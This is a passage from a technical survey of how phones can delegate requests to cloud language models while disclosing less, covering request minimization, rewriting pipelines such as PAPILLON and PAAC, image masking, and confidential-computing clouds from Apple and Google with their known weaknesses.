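Later studies suggest that a predictor should consider what the user is trying to do. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed one statement at a time and had a model score the answers. Removing health information lowered the score by 5.78 points in personal conversations, where that information helps the model respond with empathy, but raised the score by 0.19 points when the user wanted a task carried out. The points have no natural unit, so only the comparison is informative.

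Liu and colleagues also compared removing a detail with replacing it with an invented one. For health information in tasks, replacement scored 14.04 points worse, because the model treated the invented detail as a fact. If a device replaced "lithium" with another drug, the user could get a confident answer about the wrong medicine.

Details also affect one another. Liu and colleagues measure this by removing two statements, A and B, separately and together:

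I = ΔR(A, B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B))

ΔR is the change in the answer's score. In the leave example, either "hysterectomy" or "St Anne's Hospital" is enough for the model to infer that the absence is medical. Removing one might not change the score and removing both might lower it by 5 points, so I would be −5. Liu and colleagues attribute positive values of I to overlapping details, but this kind of overlap produces a negative value. Zhou and colleagues' second stage catches such cases because it tests removals together. Their first stage can still keep unnecessary details. If removing either of two details confuses the model but removing both does not, the search will keep both.

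Training a model for minimization seems to work better than instructing a general one. *Minim* (2026) describes a user-side program that filters what an AI agent sees on a web page. For a checkout task, it keeps the purchase button and drops the reviews and product descriptions. The program scored 0.101 on a measure of leaked sensitive content, compared with 0.194 to 0.312 for general models given instructions. The general models kept slightly more of what the task required.

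The decision is easier when software defines the purpose precisely. For example, an agent that sends an email calls a tool with defined fields, such as the recipient and the message. *ToolMinimize* (2026) uses those definitions to determine which personal data a call needs. In 60 test scenarios, it removed 278 of the 464 items it detected, and every task still succeeded. The field definitions alone were enough for 234 of those removals. The other 44 required judging what the text inside a field was for, which is also necessary for a free-form request.

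A photo can show the remote model more than it needs, such as the patient's name and address on a pill bottle. In *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026), a program on the user's side reads the question and blacks out the parts of the image that don't seem necessary to answer it. The remote model receives only the masked image, the question and a note that some regions are missing.

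## Rewriting a request before it leaves the device

Replacing a few words in a request leaves the rest of the user's wording intact. A local model can instead write a new request that asks for the same help and reveals less. Most systems that do this follow three steps:

1. The local model reads the original request and writes a less revealing one.
2. The remote model answers the new request.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original request, which never left the device.

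For the leave request, the first step might produce the reduced version from the first section, which mentions only medical leave and the dates. The remote model returns a draft, and the local model adds the manager's name and, if the user wants, a mention of the operation. The remote model's operator learns that someone is taking medical leave, but not why or where.

The medicine question might become "Which painkillers are safe after abdominal surgery for someone taking lithium?" This hides the hysterectomy and leaves unclear who takes the lithium. The local model then has almost nothing to add, and it could drop a warning when it rephrases the answer. If the first step had also removed "lithium", the third step couldn't fix the answer, because a local model that could identify the interaction with ibuprofen wouldn't have needed help.

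### PAPILLON

In *PAPILLON*, Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) named this task privacy-conscious delegation and built a pipeline that later researchers use as their starting point. They collected 901 real requests to ChatGPT that contained PII, mostly job and visa applications, financial matters and emails that users had pasted in. A program tries many versions of the local model's instructions and keeps those that score best on answer quality and leakage, without retraining the model.

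The best version used Llama-3.1-8B locally and GPT-4o mini remotely. On 237 test requests, a language model judged its final answers at least as good as ChatGPT's original answers 85.5% of the time. The rewritten requests contained 7.5% of the private details on average. Blanking out the private details and sending the rest to GPT-4o mini scored 77.2% on quality.

The quality figure is approximate, because people who compared 50 pairs of answers agreed with the judge only about two-thirds of the time. The leakage figure is more reliable, since people agreed with 86% of those judgments, but it covers only explicit identifiers such as names and companies. Li and colleagues point out that medical conditions are also private and are harder to extract. The 7.5% is therefore of little use for estimating how often PAPILLON would pass on a medical detail such as a user's hysterectomy.

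Much of the quality came from the local model. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the remote model, the pipeline scored 83.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo alone scored only 64.3% when it received the full requests. The local model had the original request and apparently used it to make up for weak remote answers.

Some rewrites failed to convey what the user wanted. When one user wanted an email rewritten, PAPILLON sent the remote model a question about cost-effective transportation. A version built on the larger Mistral Small protected people's names better than their nationalities or employers. It also protected private details less well in text the user wanted translated. An assistant could similarly expose private details in a message from the user's manager.

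### Smaller local models

Llama-3.1-8B is too large for most phones. Li and colleagues ran PAPILLON with six local models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, their August 2026 paper on estimating k-anonymity. They measured each model before and after optimizing its instructions on 166 requests in which users disclosed something about themselves.

| Local model | Quality before | Quality after | PII leaked before | PII leaked after |
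|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 26.9% | 45.6% | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3% | 48.1% | 44.5% | 33.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47.5% | 64.8% | 54.4% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 67.4% | 29.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 79.7% | 35.1% | 66.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 82.8% | 24.9% | 35.8% |

Optimization raised leakage in four of the six models, probably because the program rewarded good answers, well-formed requests and a high estimated k, but not low PII leakage. The k scores barely changed for most models, so the choice of instructions depended mainly on quality. A local model can get better answers by copying more of the user's request.

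The same Llama-3.1-8B leaked only 7.5% in the 2024 experiment, where the program did penalize leakage. The two experiments also used different optimizers and training requests, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Even with the penalty, leakage from the smallest model in 2024, Llama-3.2-1B, rose from 27.8% to 39.3%, while its quality rose from 41.2% to 58.0%.

Llama-3.2-3B has the best balance among the models that fit on a phone, but a third of its final answers were worse than the original ChatGPT answers.

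### Training a model to avoid every leak

Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to rewrite requests. Their data set, DelegateCI-Bench, contains 3,167 requests, each with a list of essential details, which the remote model needs, and a list of non-essential details, which are sensitive and unnecessary. "I'm allergic to peanuts" is essential when someone wants ideas for hiking snacks and non-essential when they want a Python script. In the leave request, the length of the absence and the start date are essential, while the operation and the hospital are not. In the medicine question, both the operation and the drug are arguably essential.

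Most of the general requests are synthetic. A program chose the details for each list, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a request around them. GPT-4o then sorted the details again without seeing the lists, and Huang and colleagues kept the request only if its sorting largely matched the original lists. They added 345 real requests from WildChat. For the medical part, they took 950 exam questions and had GPT-4o insert personal details that didn't affect the answer.

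During training, the model wrote eight versions of each request and received a reward R for each:

R = −1 if any non-essential detail gets through

R = ρ^α × L otherwise

Here ρ is the share of essential details that the rewrite keeps, α is a number between 0 and 1, and L is 1 but shrinks if the rewrite is too long. The table shows the rewards for versions of the leave request, with α = 0.5 for illustration and L = 1.

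| Rewrite | Reward |
|---|---|
| Email asking for three weeks of leave from 2 March | 1 |
| Email asking for leave from 2 March | 0.71 |
| Email asking for some leave | 0 |
| Email asking for three weeks of leave from 2 March for a hysterectomy | −1 |
| The full original request | −1 |

Leaking one detail lowers the reward as much as leaking them all, so the model can't make up for a leak by writing a more useful request. Because α is below 1, keeping the first essential detail adds more reward than keeping the second. This gives the model a clear signal early in training, when it keeps few essential details.

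Removing either half of the reward made the rewriter much worse. Without the penalty, the model leaked something in 49.7% of general requests, compared with 8.0% under the full reward. Without the reward for essential details, it kept only 29.9% of those details in medical questions, compared with 71.0% under the full reward.

The next table compares the trained rewriter with other methods. GPT-4o was the remote model for all of them. Llama-3.1-8B merged the answers for every method except Presidio, whose users received GPT-4o's answer directly. PUFT, by Ngong and colleagues, instructs a general model to sort the details before rewriting. A leak means at least one non-essential detail survived.

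| Method | General: requests with a leak | General: won or tied against GPT-4o | Medical: requests with a leak | Medical: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | None sent | 87.2% | None sent | 60.7% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| PUFT | 5.1% | 92.7% | 28.5% | 62.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 8.0% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o with the full request | All sent | – | All sent | 79.5% |

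PAPILLON leaked least on general requests. On medical questions, it gave worse answers than the local model alone and leaked in almost half of them, so users would have been better off without a handoff. The trained rewriter gave the best answers in both groups, although it led Presidio by only 2.5 points on medical questions. Presidio also leaked less on those questions, probably because many of the inserted details were identifiers it is designed to detect.

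### Why a broader test found far more leaks

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini check the rewrites for leaks. It found at least one kind of leak in 68.4% of the trained rewriter's output.

| Kind of leak | Trained rewriter | PAPILLON | PUFT | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: the detail appears almost word for word | 23.0% | 15.8% | 21.0% | 51.8% |
| Semantic: a paraphrase gives it away | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
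| Inferential: a reader could work it out | 8.0% | 12.8% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Combination: several clues narrow down who is asking | 39.6% | 50.8% | 39.2% | 34.6% |
| At least one of these | 68.4% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 86.2% |

The 8.0% headline rate for general requests is so much lower because it counts only details on the non-essential list, checking each one for matching words or very similar phrasing. The training reward used the same check, so the rewriter had been trained to pass it. GPT-4o mini used the list only as a hint and could flag anything in the rewrite, including essential details. If the rewritten medicine question mentions lithium, the headline check finds no leak, but GPT-4o mini may well report one.

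Most of the difference comes from combinations of details. A rewrite could keep quasi-identifiers such as the user's job, city and dates of absence, a combination that few other people would share.

Neither figure is the true leak rate. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model and may flag too much. But its results undercut Huang and colleagues' claim that their system has the lowest combined rate of direct and semantic leaks. The paper reports 25.2% for their system, 23.4% for PUFT and 20.0% for PAPILLON. They acknowledge that their reward is weak against inference and against an operator who links several requests.

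*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes a similar criticism of sanitization in general (removing, masking or generalizing parts of a request). It describes the protection as surface-level and unable to withstand motivated adversaries. This weakness matters more when someone is trying to identify the user than when the user only wants to keep unnecessary details out of a company's logs.

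### Invented details

A rewriter can also add sensitive information that the user never gave. GPT-4o mini detected such additions in 6.6% of the trained rewriter's output and 9.2% of PAPILLON's. For example, one medical question was about a young child who suddenly turned pale and stopped running, and the rewrite described the child as "playing with a pet Chihuahua".

The invented dog probably did no harm, but other invented details could. If a rewriter turned "after a hysterectomy" into "after cancer surgery", the remote model might give different advice about painkillers. The operator might also store a false diagnosis under the user's account. The check for leaked details would miss this, because the invented detail isn't on either list. A device could compare the rewrite with the original before sending it and reject anything new, but it would have to distinguish a fair generalization,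 such as "abdominal surgery", from an invented detail, such as "cancer surgery".

### Adding noise and asking for an outline

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) varies the protection from request to request. Software on the device finds named entities, such as people and places, and adds up their sensitivity. A small classifier then chooses whether to send the request whole, answer it locally or use a combined route. Context has a limited effect. The word "I" in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" triggers protection for "Tokyo", while a geography question about the city doesn't.

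On the combined route, the device replaces sensitive entities at random. It uses a technique called randomized response, which keeps the true value with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

K is the number of possible values, and ε (the privacy budget) controls the noise. Suppose the device has a list of ten hospitals (K = 10), ε is 2, and the user's request names St Anne's. The device sends "St Anne's" with probability 7.39 / 16.39 = 0.45 and each of the other nine names with probability 0.06. An operator who sees "St Anne's" can't be sure that the user named it. A smaller ε would make the device less likely to send the true name, and at ε = 0 all ten names would be equally likely.

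PRISM applies this step twice, first to the entity's category and then to its value, and splits the privacy budget ε between them. When the entity is very sensitive, the category gets more of the budget. Under the paper's own formula, a larger ε means less noise, so this split weakens protection for the category and strengthens it for the value, although Zhan and colleagues describe it as stronger protection for the category.

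The remote model returns a short outline of an answer to the altered request, called a semantic sketch, and the local model writes the full answer from the outline and the original request. The local model can ignore a wrong hospital name when it writes the leave email, but a wrong drug name would spoil the outline for the medicine question. A detector of standard named entities might also miss the drug name, and the device could then send the question unaltered.

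In tests on 160 prompts, GPT-4o rated PRISM's answers 6.88 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for a method that added noise to the entities in every prompt. A quarter of the prompts were general-knowledge questions, and PRISM could send harmless prompts unaltered. The average doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the outlines and how much from leaving such prompts alone. On a laptop with a graphics card, PRISM took 7.9 seconds per prompt, compared with 17.8 for answering locally, and used less than half the energy.

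### Placeholders for tasks with several steps

Free rewriting suits a single question better than a task that requires the assistant to use tools. An agent cancelling an airline booking has nothing to pass to the booking system if all it has is a paraphrase such as "the customer's reservation". *PAAC* uses typed placeholders, which hide a value but show what kind of value it is. To calculate the money left after rent, the remote model can plan "subtract RENT from BALANCE" without seeing either amount.

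The work then goes back and forth:

1. The local model proposes which words to hide, and ordinary software replaces them and records each pair in a table on the device.
2. The remote model plans the next action using the placeholders.
3. The software puts the real values back and runs the tool.
4. The local model summarizes the result, and the software hides the sensitive parts before sending the summary.

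The table only grows, so a value the device hid in the first step stays hidden even if the local model later overlooks it. Restoring a value needs no language model, which removes one chance for error. The local model still has to recognize sensitive values in the first place, and any it misses go out unchanged.

The tests covered airline customer service, retail customer service and 20 tasks from GAIA, with Qwen3-4B as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash as the remote one. Under the strictest privacy settings, PAAC leaked 16% to 20% of the private entities. A version of PAPILLON adapted for tools leaked 87% to 96%, and an adapted PRISM leaked 47% to 56%. PAPILLON's rate in its original test was 7.5%. It was probably so much higher here because the small local model had to hide details without breaking the tool calls that depended on them.

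Placeholders reveal the type of each value by design, and they work only if the remote model doesn't need the value itself. A placeholder can stand for the manager's email address in the leave request, but not for the drug name in the medicine question, because "Which painkillers are safe if I take DRUG1?" has no useful answer. In travel planning, a remote model likewise can't use what it knows about a city whose name the device has hidden, unless it has tools to look things up.

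### Removing parts of a photo

The image-masking software in *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* works in three stages. If a user asks for the dose on a pill bottle's label, the software first determines which kinds of sensitive content the question requires, such as text but not faces. It then selects the relevant object, such as one bottle among several. Finally, it selects which words on that object to show, so the dose could stay visible while the patient's name is hidden.

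Masking reduced accuracy somewhat with Claude Opus 5.5 as the remote model but hardly at all with GPT-6.1 Sol. On one set of photos, Sol's share of correct answers rose from 82.6% to 85.3%, while Opus's fell from 82.2% to 79.0%. On a second set, Sol's share barely changed and Opus's fell from 91.1% to 86.5%. The privacy gains were larger. When asked where photos in the first set were taken, Sol came within one kilometer for 5.8% of the masked photos, down from 25.7% of the originals. In the second set, face-recognition software matched 4.5% of the faces that weren't needed to answer the questions, down from 98.9%. Location was harder to hide from Opus, which still came within 25 kilometers for 34.2% of the masked photos.

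A harder test used 99 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same photo, but only one needed a particular sensitive detail. The software kept the detail for that question and hid it for the other in 69.6% of pairs, compared with 29.1% for cropping the photo to the relevant object. Most errors came from incorrectly determining what the question required. In 28 of the 30 unnecessary text leaks the researchers examined, the software had wrongly classified the text as needed.

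### Hiding what the task is for

A request can reveal a secret even after the device has removed every name and number. In an example from *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a health authority asks how to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. An operator could infer that an outbreak is under way without learning which hospitals or how many supplies are involved.

The PriCon system disguises the task itself. The local model first expresses the problem in neutral mathematical terms, then restates it as an unrelated story. For example, a problem about hospitals competing for supplies becomes one about computing jobs competing for chips. This hides the setting, but the remote model's operator can still tell that someone is allocating scarce resources.

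To hide that too, PriCon turns the allocation problem into a search for the shortest route through a network. Each layer of the network stands for a hospital, each link for an amount that hospital could receive, and the link's length for the harm from any shortage, so the shortest route gives the best allocation. The remote model receives only a question about routing data through a communication network, and the device translates the answer back into an allocation.

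Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 reasoning, planning and coding tasks. When the device removed only sensitive values, the remote model's first guess about the request's purpose was right 93% to 99% of the time. When PriCon hid both the setting and the type of problem, the rate fell to about zero. When the real request was hidden among 20 decoys, the rate was between 3% and 30%, depending on the local model and on what the remote model had to guess.

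All the final solutions were correct, whether from PriCon or another method, so the test can't show whether the disguise reduces accuracy on harder problems. The models in the local role included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, neither of which runs on a phone. Each task took an average of five to eight exchanges with the remote model and about 2 to 2.5 million tokens. Even at the lowest input price in the first section, two million tokens cost $1.50.

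The method could suit someone who wants to fit hospital appointments around a shift schedule, because the device could present this as a problem about assigning jobs to machines. It doesn't suit the leave request, because an email about something else would be useless.

### The gain over answering locally

A rewritten request still discloses something, so sending it is worthwhile only if the remote model's answer is better than the local model's. The table compares the two under PAAC's strictest privacy settings. The last column shows how much of the gap between the local and remote models each method closed.

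| Test | Local model alone | With reduced disclosure | Remote model with everything | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON, requests with PII | 81.5% | 85.5% | 88.2% | 60% |
| Trained rewriter, medical, 1.5B local model | 34.0% | 41.2% | 79.5% | 16% |
| Trained rewriter, medical, 7B local model | 47.3% | 62.0% | 79.5% | 46% |
| Trained rewriter, medical, 8B local model | 60.7% | 66.7% | 79.5% | 32% |
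| PRISM, rating out of 10 | 5.09 | 6.88 | 8.14 | 59% |
| PAAC, airline tasks | 49.3% | 64.0% | 88.7% | 37% |
| PAAC, retail tasks | 37.7% | 58.5% | 59.6% | 95% |
| Masked photos, GPT-6.1 Sol, 7B local model | 63.4% | 85.3% | 82.6% | All |

PAPILLON gained only 4 points while disclosing 7.5% of the private details, so for most everyday requests a user who cares about privacy might reasonably prefer the local answer. Sending a rewritten request that discloses less is easier to justify when the local model is weak at the task, as with photos and customer service.

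The medical rows show a problem with the last step of the pipeline, in which a local model merges the answers. The same trained model rewrote the questions in all three rows and GPT-4o answered them, so the differences come from the local model. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 41.2% of final answers were correct, while Presidio scored 64.2% on the same questions by passing on GPT-4o's answers unchanged. A phone with a small local model should therefore probably show the remote answer unchanged when there are no removed details to put back.

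### When the sensitive fact is the question

In *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, Grötzner and Tippe (2026) tested a system that rewrites requests according to written privacy rules. It neutralized 90% of the risks to trade secrets, compared with less than 5% for pattern matching. But they used a large model as a stand-in for the local one, and they conclude that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters can't yet do the reasoning this rewriting requires.

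They also found a limit that better models won't remove, which they call semantic coupling. If a user asks what a company's own error code means, the rewrite has to keep the code or the question can't be answered, but the code reveals which company's system the user has.

The medicine question has the same structure, because the advice depends on the lithium. A good rewriter would therefore change little, since removing the mention of lithium could make the answer dangerous.

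Under the first section's rule, if avoiding a wrong answer is worth $200, sending the full question to GPT-4o is worth about $38 more than relying on Llama-3.1-8B. With the trained rewriter, the 6-point gain on medical questions is worth only $12. The rewritten question would still disclose the lithium, so rewriting would lose most of the benefit while removing little of the exposure. The assistant should either send this question intact or keep it on the device.

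Wang and colleagues suggest using a local knowledge base to handle questions about particular medications. That would suit this question well, because drug references already list the interaction between lithium and ibuprofen. The phone could look it up without disclosing anything, provided the local model detected that a lookup was needed.

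## Clouds built so that the operator cannot read requests

Rewriting a request helps little when the sensitive detail is the point of the question. Confidential computing lowers the exposure term E without changing the request. The device sends all of it, including the mention of lithium, to a server designed so that its operator can't read the request.

The model on that server needs readable text, so it can't use the end-to-end encryption that keeps messaging apps' servers from reading messages. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data that stays encrypted, but so far it is practical only for simple tasks. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), security firm NCC Group's audit of Google's system, says that a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks. Apple and Google therefore let the server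 decrypt the request and try to ensure that nobody can look inside the machine while it does so.

Suppose the user would pay $50 to keep a company from learning about the operation and the lithium. On an ordinary server, E is then $50, which exceeds the $38 gain estimated for the medicine question in the first section, so the assistant should keep the question on the device. If a protected server has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the request, E falls to 5 cents and the handoff is worthwhile.

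For the leave email, the gain was only 13 cents, so the exact chance of exposure matters more. If exposing the operation would do $20 of harm, sending the full text is worthwhile at a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure, where E is 2 cents, but not at 1 in 100, where E is 20 cents. These chances are invented, and a device maker has no good way to measure the real chance.

### How a server proves what it is running

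The proof is a signed statement called an attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how it works in hardware of this kind. The manufacturer builds secrets into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip signs a hash of the server's software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the software changes. A phone can compare this hash with those of approved software and refuse to send anything if none matches.

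Most clouds of this kind process requests in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the processor that encrypts its own memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes how this separates three roles that one company usually combines. The cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

### The path of a request through Private Cloud Compute

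Apple's first Private Cloud Compute servers use its own chips and a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 document that introduced the system, describes a path that the medicine question would follow like this:

1. The iPhone assembles the request, which consists of the question, the model it needs and some settings.
2. It asks a load balancer, which spreads work across Apple's servers, for machines that are free. This message contains nothing that identifies the user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without showing whose it is.
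3. The load balancer offers a small group of servers. The phone checks their attestations and rejects any server whose software doesn't match an entry in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can open it. The load balancer handles the encrypted request but has no key.
5. A server decrypts the question, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

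Apple built this around five requirements.

| Requirement | In plain words | One way Apple tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses the request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | Each restart gives the server's storage new random encryption keys, so nobody can read anything left there |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical barriers prevent misuse, so users don't depend on company policy | The server runs only code that Apple has signed |
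| No privileged runtime access | Staff can't look inside, even to fix an outage | The server has no remote login or debugging tools |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't pick out one user without attacking the whole system | The load balancer doesn't know whose request it is handling |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can check the software that the servers really run | Apple publishes the software and a log that it can't secretly edit |

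With non-targetability, an attacker who takes over a single server would see only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose. This protects the user well against an employer who wants to know about the lithium, but less well against a thief who will take anyone's medical details.

The promise to keep nothing depends on the software. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), an independent analysis, points out that the servers see each request and could store it, and that cryptography can't force a machine to delete data. The fifth requirement is therefore especially important, because outsiders have to examine the software to confirm that it deletes what it should. Apple lets them run it on a Mac in a Virtual Research Environment. But Apple publishes only part of the source code, and it may release the software up to 90 days after adding the software's fingerprint to the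 log. During that time, phones can accept a release that no outsider has examined.

Outside auditors also report every quarter on how Apple sets up and protects the servers. Apple notes that the auditors give no assurance about its AI services. The most recent report Apple listed in July 2026 covered the year to April 30, so it excludes the servers added in June.

### The extension to Google's data centers

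Those new servers are in Google Cloud and handle Apple's most demanding requests. They combine protections from three companies. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) encrypt the memory of a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a physical one, so that Google's own software on the same server can't read it. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips protect the data while the model runs. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the hardware is genuine and that the server starts with the right software.

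Apple doesn't consider these products sufficient by themselves. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says it applies its transparency rules to every layer of software, from the firmware up. It keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google couldn't break the chain of verification.

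*The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) argues that the extension adds independent checks but also more vendors, firmware and supply chains that users have to trust. Both points are right. The second vendor makes it harder to pass off a fake server as real, but it helps less if a genuine server has a flaw that exposes its memory. A server with parts from three companies also has more places for such a flaw.

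Apple still decides which software its devices will trust, so Google can't simply install its own. But Apple introduced the protections gradually during the summer 2026 preview, so early testers used servers that lacked some of them. The announcement didn't list the missing protections.

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government made a demand that Google had to obey but Apple would have fought. If the design works, Google would have nothing readable to hand over. The government would have to make Apple approve altered software, and iPhones would accept that software only once it appeared in the public log. Even a secret order would therefore leave a public record, though someone would still have to notice what the new software did.

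NVIDIA overstates what the technology can guarantee when it says that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Anderson and colleagues explain that whoever designs a chip can always add a hidden way to copy data out of it, because the chip has to access the data to process it. Their argument is about Google's chips but applies equally to Apple's and NVIDIA's.

### Google's Private AI Compute

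Google launched its own protected cloud in November 2025 and promised that "not even Google" could access the data. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) gives two early uses on Pixel phones: suggestions from a feature called Magic Cue and summaries of recordings in more languages. The models run on Google's own chips, called TPUs. Enclaves on other servers handle the request before it reaches the model and check the answer against Google's policies before returning it.

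An iPhone itself checks the server's attestation, but in the design that NCC Group audited, a Pixel phone relied on Google to check Google's own servers. The phone encrypted its request with a public key built into its software, and Google kept the matching private key in an internal system called Keystore. Keystore would decrypt the request only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages computing tasks across Google. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's attestation.

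This arrangement protects users against a rogue employee much better than against the company. Anderson and colleagues conclude that user data could reach outsiders only if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to allow it. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue false tokens to a server that copied requests. The auditors consider such power unavoidable because Google makes the chips. Making the chips does give Google an unavoidable power to hide channels in them, but issuing false tokens would be much easier than secretly modifying a chip. False tokens could be harder to use if the phone checked the server directly.

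NCC Group spent 100 person-days on its review. The main privacy problem was that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use the timing of messages to work out who had sent a request. NCC Group rated the exploitability of this problem as low. Google replied that so many people use the system at once that matching requests to users would be difficult.

The audit excluded the phone apps and the AMD technology behind the enclaves. The auditors lacked access to the systems, so to check that crashes didn't save user data, they watched over a shared screen while Google staff triggered crashes. They also had to accept Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data.

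Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of another audit. Phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data.

The same announcement included a plan to give up statelessness, the system's practice of erasing everything when a task ended. Google wants assistants to remember earlier conversations on any of the user's devices, so it will store that information in encrypted form on its servers, with the keys only on the user's devices. An enclave will decrypt the information when a model needs it. A user could then ask about painkillers without mentioning the hysterectomy again. But a compromised enclave might reveal months of stored conversations as well as the current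 question, so each handoff would put more at risk.

| | Private Cloud Compute on Apple chips | Private Cloud Compute in Google Cloud | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the server software | Apple | Apple | Google |
| Designs the main protective hardware | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Google and AMD |
| Runs the data center | Apple | Google | Google |
| Checks the server before it gets a request | The user's device | The user's device | Google's systems in the 2025 design; the September 2026 plans add the device |
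| Hides the user's IP address | Another company | Another company | Cloudflare and Fastly |

### How a request could still leak

Someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat its memory encryption. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they used a device costing under $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. This let them extract secret keys, including in some cases the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with those signing keys could read a request while pretending that it was running in a protected machine. The researchers also used extracted keys to undermine NVIDIA's protections.

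The attack exploits a compromise that chip makers accepted to protect much larger memories. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that early Intel enclaves used stronger memory encryption, while current server chips encrypt identical data identically. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values and gradually work out what they are.

The report mentions no evidence that anyone has used TEE.fail outside research. AMD planned no fix because its product isn't meant to withstand physical attacks, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) gives the same reason. Confidential computing is supposed to protect users from the company that owns the data center, so excluding physical attacks seems less reasonable here than it might be for a home computer.

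Apple's design accounts for attackers with physical access. Its rule about two vendors should mean that a stolen Intel key isn't enough to fake a server, and non-targetability makes it hard to steer a particular person's request to a compromised server. The researchers attacked Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't directly apply to Apple's own chips. Google's enclaves use AMD's technology, which NCC Group's audit left out.

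Attestation also can't detect a mistake in approved software. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* notes that it certifies which program is running, not whether the program behaves as promised. In July 2026, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, from the security firm Sentry, described such a mistake in Private Cloud Compute. Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found a flaw in the software that prepares a server as it starts. The flaw let an attacker write files with full system privileges and redirect the server's operating data to another machine. A phone's attestation check would still have passed, because the faulty program was the one Apple had published.

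Selmanaj's demonstration required control over the server's configuration, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. Apple paid a $150,000 reward, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026). Although the flaw counts against Apple's software, the case is also evidence for Apple's transparency, since Selmanaj found the flaw with research tools that Apple provides. The same flaw in an unpublished system could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

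The protection ends when a request goes to another company's ordinary servers. If the user asks Siri to put the medicine question to ChatGPT, OpenAI can read it. Some AI companies offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no logs after processing a request, while confidential computing is meant to prevent the operator from seeing the request at all. In June 2026, a developer asked on Apple's forum (*Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*) what guarantees would cover requests that go to third-party models. The answer will matter more if Apple lets users replace the server model behind Siri AI.

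### Whether a protected service still needs permission

Apple sends requests to Private Cloud Compute without asking the user. An earlier feature in its Photos app led to a dispute over whether strong privacy technology justifies not asking.

Enhanced Visual Search lets people search their photos for landmarks such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the photos have no location data. The phone looks for places in the pictures and matches them against an index on Apple's servers. The matching uses homomorphic encryption, so the server never decrypts the data it compares. Homomorphic encryption differs from confidential computing and is stronger in one respect, because Private Cloud Compute has to decrypt each request. Kun, who writes about homomorphic encryption, says Apple released the feature in October 2024 and turned it on by default.

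Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, criticized Enhanced Visual Search that December. According to Pixel Envy's *Apple Photos’ ‘Enhanced Visual Search’ Matches Possible Landmarks Remotely*, Johnson believes that computing is private only if it happens entirely on the user's own computer, and that Apple made the choice silently. Johnson also objected to having to trust scientific papers that almost nobody had read. In a post that Tsai (2025) collected, the cryptographer Matthew Green complained about the quiet launch, calling it "how you slip something under the radar while everyone is distracted".

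Creative Bloq's *iPhone and Mac users are upset over Apple's automatic AI photo analysis* quotes another developer, Michael Tsai, who wrote that users can't effectively opt out if the phone uploads data about their photos before they have ever used the search.

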